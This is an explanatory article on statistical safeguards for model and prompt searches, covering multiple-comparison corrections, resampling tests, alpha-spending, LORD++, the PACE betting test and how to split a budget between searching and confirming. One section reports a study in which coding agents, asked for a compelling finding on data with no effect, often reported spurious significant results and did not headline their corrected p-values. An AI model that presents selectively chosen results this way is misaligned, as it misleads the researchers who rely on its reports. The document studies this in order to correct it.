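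Under Benjamini–Hochberg, whether a result passes depends on the other results. In the example, 0.028 passes because five of the other p-values are smaller. If the other nine had all been large, it would have needed to be at or below 0.005. Benjamini and Hochberg show this with a real trial of two heart-attack treatments, which had 15 comparisons in one group of outcomes. The original researchers reported lower mortality, with a p-value of 0.0095. Three results pass under Bonferroni, and mortality is a fourth that passes only under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini and Hochberg take this as support for the mortality claim. But the 5% guarantee is for the list of four results, so a doctor who reads only the mortality claim can't apply the guarantee to it alone.

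### Which procedure allows dependent tests

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid regardless of how the tests depend on one another. The original proof for Benjamini–Hochberg required independent tests, which is unrealistic for candidates that answer the same items. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence, in which a high score for one useless candidate never makes high scores for the others less likely. This condition often holds when candidates are compared with the same baseline, because a baseline score that is low by chance raises every candidate's lead.

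The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee for positively dependent tests doesn't cover a table of all pairs. If candidate B gets lucky, A's lead over B shrinks while B's lead over C grows, so those two comparisons tend to move in opposite directions. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is valid under any kind of dependence, but it divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 2.9 for ten tests, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand.

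Holm is the better choice when only a few results have small p-values. Both Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli allow any dependence between tests. In the worked example, Holm accepts three results and Benjamini–Yekutieli accepts one, even though Holm gives the stronger guarantee. But the Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold rises above Holm's at the fifth-smallest p-value among ten tests, the sixth among 100 and the eighth among 1,000. In a large set, Benjamini–Yekutieli can therefore accept more results even if fewer than 1% of the changes have real effects.

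The plan should specify the correction procedure. Reporting two procedures is fine if the plan names one as the main analysis. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in language models, uses Benjamini–Hochberg for its main claims and Holm as a stricter check, which keeps fewer findings.

Some tests can't produce a p-value small enough to pass any of these procedures. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) describes an evaluation with only six comparisons per prompt. The smallest possible p-value was 1/7, or about 0.14, so Benjamini–Hochberg could never accept anything. Using few seeds causes the same problem. A test that randomly flips the signs of ten paired differences has a smallest two-sided p-value of about 0.002, which cannot pass Bonferroni for 100 comparisons, however large the gain.

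### Resampling the maximum when candidates are alike

Bonferroni treats a hundred near-copies of one prompt as a hundred separate chances to get a lucky score, although the chance errors in their scores are mostly shared. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test that measures how much of this error is shared. White intended it for economic forecasting, where researchers often have only one history to test on. For a model search with independent test items, the procedure is as follows.

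1. For every candidate, record its lead over the baseline on each item. Find the largest average lead.
2. Draw a new set of items of the same size at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and use this same set for every candidate.
3. Recompute each candidate's average lead on the new set and subtract its original average lead. What remains is noise.
4. Record the largest of these differences across all the candidates.
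5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.

The p-value is the share of repeats in which the largest difference was at least as big as the lead in step 1. If two candidates give similar answers, their differences rise and fall together, so including the second barely raises the largest difference. The table shows this effect for 100 candidates whose leads are normally distributed and equally correlated. Bonferroni requires a lead of 3.29 standard errors in every row for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

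| Correlation between leads | Lead required | Equivalent Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.28 standard errors | 98 comparisons |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 |

Comparing candidates with the same baseline is enough to produce a correlation of 0.5, if all the scores have equal and independent noise. Small edits to a common ancestor can have a much higher correlation. The saving is therefore modest for a search that tries very different ideas and large for one that mostly refines a single idea.

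White's test can show only that at least one candidate beats the baseline. Romano and Wolf's stepwise version identifies which ones do. It accepts every candidate whose lead exceeds the threshold, removes them, computes a lower threshold from the rest, and repeats until no more pass. It improves on a single threshold the way Holm improves on Bonferroni.

Arawjo compared corrections in simulated AI evaluations and recommends Romano and Wolf's procedure for p-values when there are at least 30 items. The procedure becomes unstable with fewer. Arawjo also found that confidence intervals from resampling were too narrow in almost all cases with fewer than 100 items, so the method suits large selection sets better than the 16-item sets used in some prompt searches.

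The resampling has to include every candidate. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, by Sullivan, Timmermann and White, re-examined an earlier study of 26 rules for trading shares. It applied the test to a much wider set of rules from which those 26 might have come, using a century of daily prices. A search program can include every candidate more easily than a study of past trading rules can, because it can save the item-by-item results of the candidates it rejects. For 1,000 candidates and 5,000 right-or-wrong items, those five million results fit in less than a megabyte.

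### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Finance has its own correction for the number of trials. Traders judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They can test thousands of strategies on past prices and keep the one with the highest ratio. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare the winner with the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce. For N independent trials whose ratios have a standard deviation of σ, this hurdle is

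**hurdle = σ × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718N))]**

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The part in square brackets approximates κ, the expected maximum from the first section. For 100 trials it gives 2.53, and the exact value is 2.51.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below

**(SR − hurdle) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)**

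where SR is the winner's ratio per period and T is the number of periods. The denominator allows for lopsided returns and for rare large losses, which make a measured ratio less reliable.

Suppose a trader tests 100 strategies on five years of daily data, and the best has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that the 100 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that returns are normally distributed. The hurdle is then 1.27, and the deflated ratio is 70%, well below the usual 95% threshold. If the trader had tried only ten strategies, the hurdle would be 0.79 and the deflated ratio 94%. Without a correction for selection, it would be 99.96%.

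*Backtesting* instead converts the Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio and applies the standard corrections. In the example, the t-ratio is about 3.3 and the one-sided p-value is 0.0004. Multiplying the p-value by 100 gives 0.04, so the strategy passes Bonferroni even though its deflated ratio is only 70%. The results differ because a deflated ratio of 95% requires the winner to beat the average lucky winner by 1.64 standard errors. If all 100 strategies were worthless and independent, the best would reach 95% in only about 0.15% of searches, so this threshold is far stricter than a test at the 5% level.

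Counting every run can raise the hurdle further if many strategies are near-copies, because there are then fewer independent trials than runs. Real differences between strategies can also raise it, because σ measures the whole spread of the ratios. The formula in the first section removes the real part of the spread by multiplying σ × κ by 1 − h, but the deflated ratio doesn't. The deflated ratio is useful for a quick check when a report gives only the number of trials and their spread. Resampling the maximum is more accurate when item-by-item results are available.

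### What a correction costs in data

A stricter threshold needs more data to detect the same gain. For a two-sided test with 80% power, the amount required is proportional to (z + 0.84)², where z is the threshold in standard errors. The table shows how much more data Bonferroni requires, then the number of items needed to detect a gain of 2 points when the two systems disagree on 10% of items. The last column shows the power if the researcher applies the correction without collecting more data.

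| Comparisons | Data relative to one test | Items | Power without more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,960 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3,300 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 4,700 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 7,300 | 4% |

The number of items needed rises slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 takes only about 56% more items. But without the extra data, even a small family of tests can lose a lot of power. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) reports that comparing just five search engines takes ten pairwise tests, and that holding the family-wise error rate at 5% can then push power below 60%.

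The table counts items per candidate, so confirming all 100 candidates of a search would take 100 × 4,700 = 470,000 evaluations, plus the baseline's. Confirming one finalist takes 1,960, plus the baseline's. The same factors apply to seeds, so detecting a difference of one seed standard deviation takes 16 runs per arm with one finalist and about 27 with ten.

The amount of data Benjamini–Hochberg needs depends on how many changes really help. If half of 100 changes have a real effect of the same size, finding 80% of them takes about 1.3 times the data a single test would need, because the threshold loosens as more results are accepted. If only one change in 100 helps, Benjamini–Hochberg needs about as much data as Bonferroni.

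### A corrected p-value does not correct the gain

Suppose the winner of 100 candidates leads a well-measured baseline by 4 points, with a standard error of 1 point. The p-value is 0.00006, and Bonferroni raises it to 0.006. The winner is probably better than the baseline, but the correction leaves its estimated lead at 4 points, and a winner's estimated lead is too high on average. Bonferroni and Holm also don't change which candidate has the smallest p-value, so they can keep a search from adopting a useless winner but can't help it find a better one.

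Simultaneous confidence intervals do account for selection. They are wide enough that, in 95% of experiments, every candidate's interval contains its true value. In those experiments, the winner's interval contains its true value whichever candidate wins. With Bonferroni's correction for 100 candidates, the winner's interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points, instead of the ordinary 2.0 to 6.0.

If all 100 candidates are equal to the baseline and their errors are independent, the ordinary 95% interval around the winner contains the truth only 8% of the time. To correct for this, Arawjo recommends Šidák intervals, which are slightly narrower than Bonferroni's. For m comparisons, each interval has a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m), or 99.95% when m is 100.

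Researchers reporting intervals for a list of accepted changes can use narrower ones if they need most of the intervals to be right, rather than all of them. In the worked example, Benjamini–Hochberg accepted six of the ten changes. If the tests are independent, using 97% intervals (1 − 0.05 × 6/10) instead of 95% intervals for those six keeps the expected share of wrong intervals below 5%.

All these intervals are still centred on the inflated estimate. Their width protects the claim, but a team that plans around the midpoint will usually get a worse result than it expected. The best single estimate requires either fresh evidence or an estimator that shrinks the winner's score.

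### When the search chooses its own hypotheses

The procedures above assume that the list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw the data. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because each score affects what it tries next, so correcting for the number of candidates it tried is not enough. In the voting attack described earlier, with 1,000 random lists and 4,000 items, the worthless final submission scores about 11 points above chance. It would pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,001 comparisons, which requires a lead of only 3.1 points.

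The correction has to cover every candidate the search could have produced. This is possible when the search receives only limited feedback. For example, an agent that gets one-bit replies has 14 million possible models at its seventh improvement, as counted earlier, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them takes about 5.8 times the data of a single test. But nobody can list the possibilities for an agent that reads the data freely and writes its own analysis.

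In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome, then asked coding agents for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54% of datasets with Claude Opus 5.5, 74% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% with GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% with GPT-6-Luna.

Many of the agents corrected for multiple comparisons without being asked, but none returned the corrected p-value as its headline finding. The corrections were also inconsistent. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses, and the Holm correction raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In repeated runs on random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and between a quarter and a third of those runs chose an analysis that wasn't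 among the original 26. The original list was therefore too short for the correction to guarantee anything, even though the correction made the finding non-significant.

White's test resamples saved scores, which would not solve this problem because it repeats the scoring but not the search. Gunsilius and colleagues repeat both.

1. They draw random parts of the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each.
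2. They separate the parts where its p-value is at least as small as the original from the rest.
3. They restart the agent on parts from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.
4. They multiply the original p-value by the selection multiplier, which is the agent's rate of choosing that analysis on favourable data divided by its overall rate.

If an agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of favourable parts and 7.2% of the others. The multiplier was 1.72, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. For GPT-6.1-Sol's analysis, this method gave a p-value of 0.053, while the agent's own Holm correction gave 0.70.

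In the simulated trials without any effects, the replay test cut GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays per analysis. It lost some power. When the researchers added a real effect, the replay test detected it 49% of the time with 240 replays, compared with the 79% expected of a test planned in advance. The method also needs the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often, and to respond to small parts of the data much as it does to the whole. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, no replay chose the original analysis again, so the test produced no estimate.

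Another approach is to build the correction into the search. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) studies agents that look for unusual behaviours in a target model, and limits the false discovery rate to 10% with e-BH. This variant of Benjamini–Hochberg replaces p-values with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no effect. With 100 hypotheses, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,000, while ten discoveries need at least 100 each. The guarantee holds however the e-values depend on one another, and suitably built e-values stay valid even when an agent decides how much evidence to collect as it goes. Searches with no fixed end use related methods.

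Replaying a search several hundred times is practical when one analysis takes an agent a few minutes, but not when each search trains hundreds of models. Testing the one finalist from such a search on held-back items takes far less computation. Replays are most useful for data that nobody can collect again, such as a finished survey or a historical record, where the agent has already seen all the data.

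## How can false acceptances be limited in a search with no fixed end?

A search with no fixed end cannot divide its 5% error allowance by the number of tests, because nobody knows that number in advance. It can use the allowance in ever smaller portions, regain some of it with each accepted change, or test every change at a fixed level and let a few false acceptances build up. All three methods accept far fewer useless changes than keeping whatever scores higher. Whether they produce a better final system is less clear, and in Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs the stricter rules did not produce one.

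### Why a loop cannot set a Bonferroni divisor

Every time a loop compares a new version with the current one, it runs a test. The usual rule, often called greedy acceptance, keeps the new version if it scores any higher. When evaluation is noisy, this rule can accept a new version that is identical to the old one. *Masked Erosion* (2026) gives the chance of this as half the probability that the two scores differ. If they tie 20% of the time, the rule accepts an identical version 40% of the time, so 200 such versions would lead to about 80 false acceptances.

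A researcher who sets Bonferroni's threshold for 100 tests but runs 300 has up to a 15% chance of a false acceptance, instead of the intended 5%. Planning for 10,000 tests and stopping after 100 makes the threshold 100 times stricter than necessary. Testing every change at 5% doesn't work either. As Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, a long enough sequence of useless changes will almost certainly produce a false acceptance.

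Benjamini–Hochberg has a different problem because it needs all the p-values at once (*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, 2018). A loop has to decide on each change immediately, since the next proposal builds on the result. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) studies this online setting, where the list of hypotheses may be infinite and each decision can draw only on earlier decisions.

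### Spending a fixed allowance

The simplest solution, alpha-spending, gives each test its own significance level and makes the levels add up to at most 5%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a level of 0.05/[k(k + 1)] for the kth test. The first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k levels add up to 0.05 × k/(k + 1), which never reaches 0.05. The chance of ever accepting a useless change is therefore at most 5%, however long the search runs.

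The tests may depend on one another, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it, which normally requires fresh items. Failed and interrupted tests count too, because otherwise a loop could restart until it got a lucky result.

But spending makes later tests very hard to pass. Wu and colleagues simulated searches of 40 rounds and compared spending with a plain 5% test of each change. With spending, 0.15 to 0.20% of searches had at least one false acceptance, compared with 3.35 to 3.95% with the plain test. But in all four settings, searches with spending ended with lower performance and used more evaluations. In one setting, they accepted 5.0 useful changes per search instead of 5.4 and used 7,135 paired evaluations instead of 5,960. Almost all the false acceptances that spending prevented were of changes with no effect, so preventing them did little for performance.

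They also calculated that one particular improvement, tested with at most 512 evaluations, had a 29% chance of being accepted at the 5% level and under a 5% chance at the stricter level of the tenth test. Part of that drop came from their choice of test, but even the best possible test would have accepted the improvement no more than 15% of the time at the stricter level. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent that works under the same kind of limit, counting each change it makes to itself against a fixed error budget.

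### Earning some of the allowance back

If only most accepted changes need to be improvements, the loop can control the false discovery rate instead, which lets it become more lenient as it accepts more changes. Foster and Stine introduced this idea with alpha-investing. The loop starts with a small allowance, called wealth, and uses some of it for each test. Under alpha-spending the wealth can only fall, but under alpha-investing each discovery adds to it, as *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) notes. The original method limits a modified rate, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) was among the first to control the false discovery rate itself.

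LORD++, a later method from Ramdas and colleagues, starts a new series of levels after each acceptance and adds it to the earlier ones. The table compares LORD++ with spending, using the series 1/[k(k + 1)] and an overall limit of 5% for both. LORD++ starts with a wealth of 0.025. In the last column, the loop accepts every second change.

| Test | Spending | LORD++, nothing accepted | LORD++, half accepted |
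|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 0.00023 | 0.013 |
| 20th | 0.00012 | 0.00006 | 0.014 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 0.0000025 | 0.015 |

A loop can go on testing at a significance level of about 0.015 as long as it keeps finding improvements. If it finds none, it soon has almost no chance of accepting anything, which Ramdas and colleagues call "alpha-death".

Ramdas and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, "piggybacking", where wealth from earlier discoveries allows a string of bad decisions. Self-improvement loops seem especially prone to it. When Hu and Tang scored every proposal on held-out items, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites on TREC were improvements, but across their tasks only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were. Early, easy gains would therefore loosen the threshold just as the proposals got worse. Ramdas and colleagues propose giving older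 discoveries less weight.

The LORD++ guarantee also assumes independent p-values, which is unrealistic when each proposal depends on earlier results. Some methods based on e-values avoid this assumption. *e-GAI* (2025) gives an e-value version of LORD whose significance levels still rise with the number of earlier acceptances. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) builds on it in TRUST, a rule for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools.

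TRUST limits the expected share of accepted changes that lose more than a tolerated amount. In the experiments, the limit was 30% and the tolerated loss was 10 points, so the formal guarantee is weak. TRUST also makes the test stricter for items that earlier rounds have used, by a margin of up to 2 points in these experiments. The guarantee holds only if reuse inflates a bad candidate's lead by no more than this margin, and Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate the right margin from data.

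### The betting test in PACE

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tests every change at the 5% level without correcting for the number of changes. Its test lets a loop check the result after every item and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same item.
3. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the item.
4. If only the new version is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the old one is right, multiply it by 0.5.
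5. Accept the new version as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the items run out first, keep the old version.

Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6 while 1.5⁷ is only 17.1. One loss raises the number of wins needed to ten, and two raise it to eleven.

If the new version is no better than the old one, each disagreement is at best an even bet. A win adds half the current wealth and a loss removes half, so the average wealth stays at 1 or falls. Suppose the loop stops betting once its wealth reaches 20. At most 5% of useless versions can get that far, because a larger share with at least 20 each would push the average above 1. This limit is called Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the loop checks the results. An ordinary 5% test has no such guarantee, which is why checking ten times raised its false-positive rate to 19% in an earlier example.

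The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so out of 200 useless candidates, up to 10 could pass on average. It holds only if the candidate is fixed before the test and the items have not been used in earlier rounds. Choosing the best of several candidates on the same items before betting also breaks the guarantee. The loops in the PACE experiments reused the same small set in every round, and Shawn treats the protection there as an experimental finding, not a theorem.

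The size of the bet limits which improvements the test can detect. When a loop bets half its wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the two versions disagree on 20% of items, that is a gain of about 5 points. At the same rate of disagreement, a true gain of 2 points would pass only about one time in seven, even with unlimited items. Betting a fifth of the wealth lowers the break-even gain to 2 points, but evidence for large gains builds more slowly. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues ran four bet sizes side by side and averaged the wealth, which preserves the 5% guarantee.

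### PACE with one real improvement, and with none

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, mainly with GSM8K maths problems. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit to the prompt, and the loop scored it on the same 40 items. Shawn then checked each accepted change on 120 other items. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was one large, known improvement.

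| Model and rule | Changes per run | False acceptances | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3B, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
| 3B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

PACE accepted the real improvement in every run and nothing else. The 20-point gap for the larger model came from occasional greedy runs that accepted damaging changes, and with five seeds the gap could be chance. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of items did as well as PACE on both models. PACE's practical advantage was that it could stop early, so it used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy.

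In the second experiment, the models sampled their answers at random and there was no large improvement to find. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them failed the check. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under greedy acceptance. PACE made at most one change in three runs of each model.

The check probably mislabelled some changes. A change counted as false if it did not raise accuracy on the 120 items. If two prompts disagree on 20% of items, the measured difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so some small real gains would have looked false. The difference in the number of accepted changes doesn't depend on this check.

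When a milder harmful instruction left a smaller improvement to find, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18, although 17% of greedy's changes were false. Shawn also tried an online false-discovery method. It missed the planted improvement completely at an error level of 1%, and recovered only part of the gain when the loop had 20 items.

### Fewer bad changes, but not a better system

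In the pre-registered runs described earlier, Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first was a one-sided paired test at the 5% level. The second chose the best version on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. The third was a Bayesian threshold, which used a separate pilot run to estimate how good new versions usually are.

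The simplest form of the Bayesian rule accepts a change if its measured gain exceeds −μ × e²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s is the spread of those effects and e is the noise. In the pilot with the 7B model on TREC, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, with a spread of 7.2 points. If the noise is 8 points with 16 items, the threshold is 8.9 points. With 256 items, the noise falls to 2 points and the threshold to about 0.6, so greedy acceptance is nearly correct.

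The table shows the total number of accepted changes over 32 runs (eight for each combination of model and task) and the average final gain. A harmful change is one that lowered accuracy on the 600 held-out items.

| Rule | Accepted / harmful, 16 items | Real gain | Accepted / harmful, 64 items | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 / 19 | 7.1 points | 111 / 34 | 9.3 points |
| Paired test | 3 / 0 | 2.0 | 28 / 5 | 7.7 |
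| Choose, then confirm | 31 / 5 | 5.5 | 60 / 16 | 8.6 |
| Bayesian threshold | 50 / 15 | 5.0 | 82 / 25 | 8.1 |

With 16 items, the paired test accepted only three changes, none of them harmful. On TREC it ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below with the 7B model. A new version needed at least five wins without a loss to pass. PACE would have required eight, which 16 items rarely provide, and Hu and Tang did not include it in these runs.

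Choosing and then confirming ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, and the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below, but neither difference was significant. The 95% interval for the Bayesian threshold runs from 4.3 points below greedy acceptance to 0.1 above, so the threshold is unlikely to have a worthwhile advantage in these settings.

Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared two newer models on three tasks, with 200 validation items, 30 rounds and five seeds per setting. The table averages over the six settings and counts as false every accepted change that didn't improve the test score.

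| Rule | False acceptances | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |
| Spending, Hoeffding test | 0% | 2.8 |
| Spending, Bernstein test | no changes accepted | 0 |

PACE ended above greedy acceptance in two settings and below it in four. TRUST beat PACE in all six, but its average lead over greedy acceptance is only about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent. The two spending rules accepted only three changes in total. The Hoeffding test may also have contributed to this low count, because with 200 items it requires a measured lead of about 19 points even at the first and most lenient level of 0.025.

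### An inflated score can act as a threshold

Stricter rules helped when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on items that no earlier decision had used. With 16 items, greedy decisions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points. PACE decisions raised it by 0.02, mostly by leaving the prompt unchanged, and decisions using the Bayesian threshold raised it by 0.28. This advantage disappeared over whole runs on reused items.

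This may be because luck has inflated the current version's score. With 16 items, the score averaged 13.6 points too high in the last ten rounds. A new version that shared none of this luck would have to be almost 14 points better to match it. By then greedy acceptance is already a strict rule, though nobody set a threshold, and a significance test makes it stricter still. The effective threshold is probably lower than 13.6 points, because a rewrite of the current prompt tends to inherit some of its luck.

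Hu and Tang call this "lock-in" and present it as a possible mechanism. In one setting, they drew 64 new items for every round, so the current version lost its inflated score. Over three runs, these loops accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 for loops that reused their items, and the share of harmful changes was 39% instead of 25%. The final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. These results fit the explanation, but there were only three runs, and the loops with new items also had fewer usable proposals per round.

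An inflated score could also block real improvements. In a set of runs with 256 items, the share of new versions that outscored the current one fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that gained more than 1.8 points on held-out items fell almost as far, from 32% to 2.3%, so the loops probably missed few clear improvements. Another 14% of the later versions gained between 0 and 1.8 points on held-out items, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and the loops may have missed some small improvements among them.

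### Which rule suits which search

The size of the available gains explains much of the difference between the two studies. Shawn's main planted improvement was worth more than 50 points, so a strict test could find it with 40 items. When there was no improvement, rejecting everything was the best policy. On TREC, the gains came in several steps, many too small to prove with 16 items. The greedy Qwen2.5 loops had achieved only 38 to 54% of their final gain after the first round, so a rule that rarely accepts a second change loses much of the rest.

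The risk of a false acceptance also depends on the number of proposals. Shawn's loops considered one edit per round, while Hu and Tang's took the best of four. The best of four is more likely to be a real improvement, but its score also owes more to luck. In a longer search, greedy acceptance has more chances to accept something harmful. In Gao and colleagues' runs, greedy acceptance improved quickly at first but then declined, and TRUST overtook it in the later rounds.

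The best rule also depends on whether the researcher wants few false acceptances or the best final system. If each accepted version goes straight into use, or someone has to review every change, even harmless false acceptances are a problem, and a strict rule is worth using even if it means somewhat less improvement. If only the last version matters, greedy acceptance on a reasonably large selection set is hard to improve on, given the present evidence. The researcher can then compare the final version with the starting one on held-back items.

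## How should a fixed budget be divided between searching and confirming?

A researcher who can test dozens of candidates can usually set aside about a sixth of the runs for confirmation and lose very little quality, because the last few candidates hardly raise the winner's expected quality. The loss is larger when the budget is small, when each version builds on the one before, or when the researcher has to prove that the winner beats a baseline. Statistical corrections can remove part of the bias in the winner's score without new evidence, but they rely on assumptions that an adaptive search often breaks.

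### What the safeguards cost

Each safeguard uses resources that could have gone to the search. A held-back test uses labelled items that could have been used for training, which is why Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents trained on only 80% of their labels. New seeds require computing time for both the baseline and the winner. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power, and with ten finalists, keeping the same power requires 1.7 times the data.

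Safeguards also cause delay, and how much depends on where they come in the process. Suppose a run takes six hours and 20 machines are free. Confirming only the final winner with 20 runs adds six hours to the project. Confirming every change before proposing the next adds six hours per change, or about a week over 30 changes.

### A worked example with 120 runs

Suppose candidates' true quality averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run measures it with noise of 2 points, and the budget is 120 runs. The winner's curse formula from the first section gives the winner's expected true quality and expected score for each way of dividing the runs.

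| Plan | True quality of winner | Search score of winner |
|---|---|---|
| 120 candidates, 1 run each | 1.15 | 5.75 |
| 60 candidates, 2 runs each | 1.34 | 4.0 |
| 30 candidates, 4 runs each | 1.44 | 2.9 |
| 24 candidates, 5 runs each | 1.45 | 2.6 |
| 12 candidates, 10 runs each | 1.38 | 1.9 |
| 25 candidates, 4 runs each, and 20 runs to confirm | 1.39 | 2.8 |

Trying as many candidates as possible, with one run each, produces the worst winner, even though its score is by far the best. Only a fifth of the variation in those scores comes from quality, so the search mostly picks a lucky run. With three to eight runs per candidate, the winner's quality is between 1.41 and 1.45, so a researcher doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

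The last plan keeps 20 runs for confirmation. Compared with testing 30 candidates at four runs each, it lowers the winner's expected quality by 0.05 points, or about 4%, but gives the researcher an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2/√20 = 0.45 points instead of a score about 1.4 points too high. The loss in quality is small because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. Dropping from 30 candidates to 25 lowers it only from 2.04 standard deviations to 1.97.

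### When confirmation costs more

With a budget of 30 runs, the same 20 confirmation runs would leave 10 for the search, and the winner's expected quality would fall from about 1.0 to 0.7. A researcher may then prefer to use fewer runs for confirmation and accept a less precise estimate.

Comparing the winner with a baseline also takes many runs. If the baseline has no reliable score yet, the 20 confirmation runs have to cover both, and ten runs each give a standard error of 0.89 points for the difference. The winner's expected lead over an average candidate is 1.39 points, and the test will often fail to detect a real lead of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the project would need about 140 runs in all, more than 80 of them for confirmation.

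The example also assumes that the search draws its candidates from a fixed population. If each version builds on the last, progress may be roughly proportional to the length of the search, and stopping a sixth earlier would lose about a sixth of the gain. Hu and Tang's loops differed in how long they kept improving. The Qwen3.5-4B loops got nearly all of their gain from a single rewrite, so a shorter search would have lost little of it, while the Qwen2.5 loops on TREC improved for longer.

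The loss can be larger when the list of options is fixed and the only way to confirm is to withhold data from the choice. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated a trial of job training at 13 American sites. Choosing the best site using half of the data, and keeping the other half to estimate its effect, lowered the average effect of the chosen site by $514, or about 26%. This split withholds far more data than the sixth in the example, and because the list of 13 sites is fixed, researchers can't offset the loss by trying fewer options.

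### Spending more on the candidates that matter

The plans in the table give every candidate the same number of runs, which wastes some on clearly poor candidates. Successive halving instead measures all candidates briefly, drops the worst, measures the rest more thoroughly, and repeats until few enough remain. Racing is similar, but drops a candidate only when a statistical test shows it is behind.

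*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added both methods to systems in which language models write algorithms for problems such as bin packing or route planning. Of six strategies given the same evaluation budget, scoring every algorithm on the full set of training problems was the worst or second-worst in 11 of 14 settings, because the budget then covered so few algorithms. But the best fixed number of problems per algorithm varied widely. On bin packing, the algorithms ranked the same on every problem, so one problem was enough. On a varied set of mathematical functions, algorithms chosen on a single function did far worse than the rest. Racing, which doesn't require choosing the number in advance, came first in eight of the 14 settings.

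The split between restarting a search and running it longer is equally hard to fix in advance. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary search methods on five tasks and found that the best split depended on the method, the task and the total budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with one start was the best with forty starts.

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) explicitly divided the budget between guiding the search and choosing the winner. Their method, EvalAlloc, scores the first ten agent designs on all 300 search items and later ones on only 60. After the search, it compares the designs on growing sets of 30, 60, 120 and finally 300 items, keeping the best 30, then 15, then 8, then one. It reuses every result it already has.

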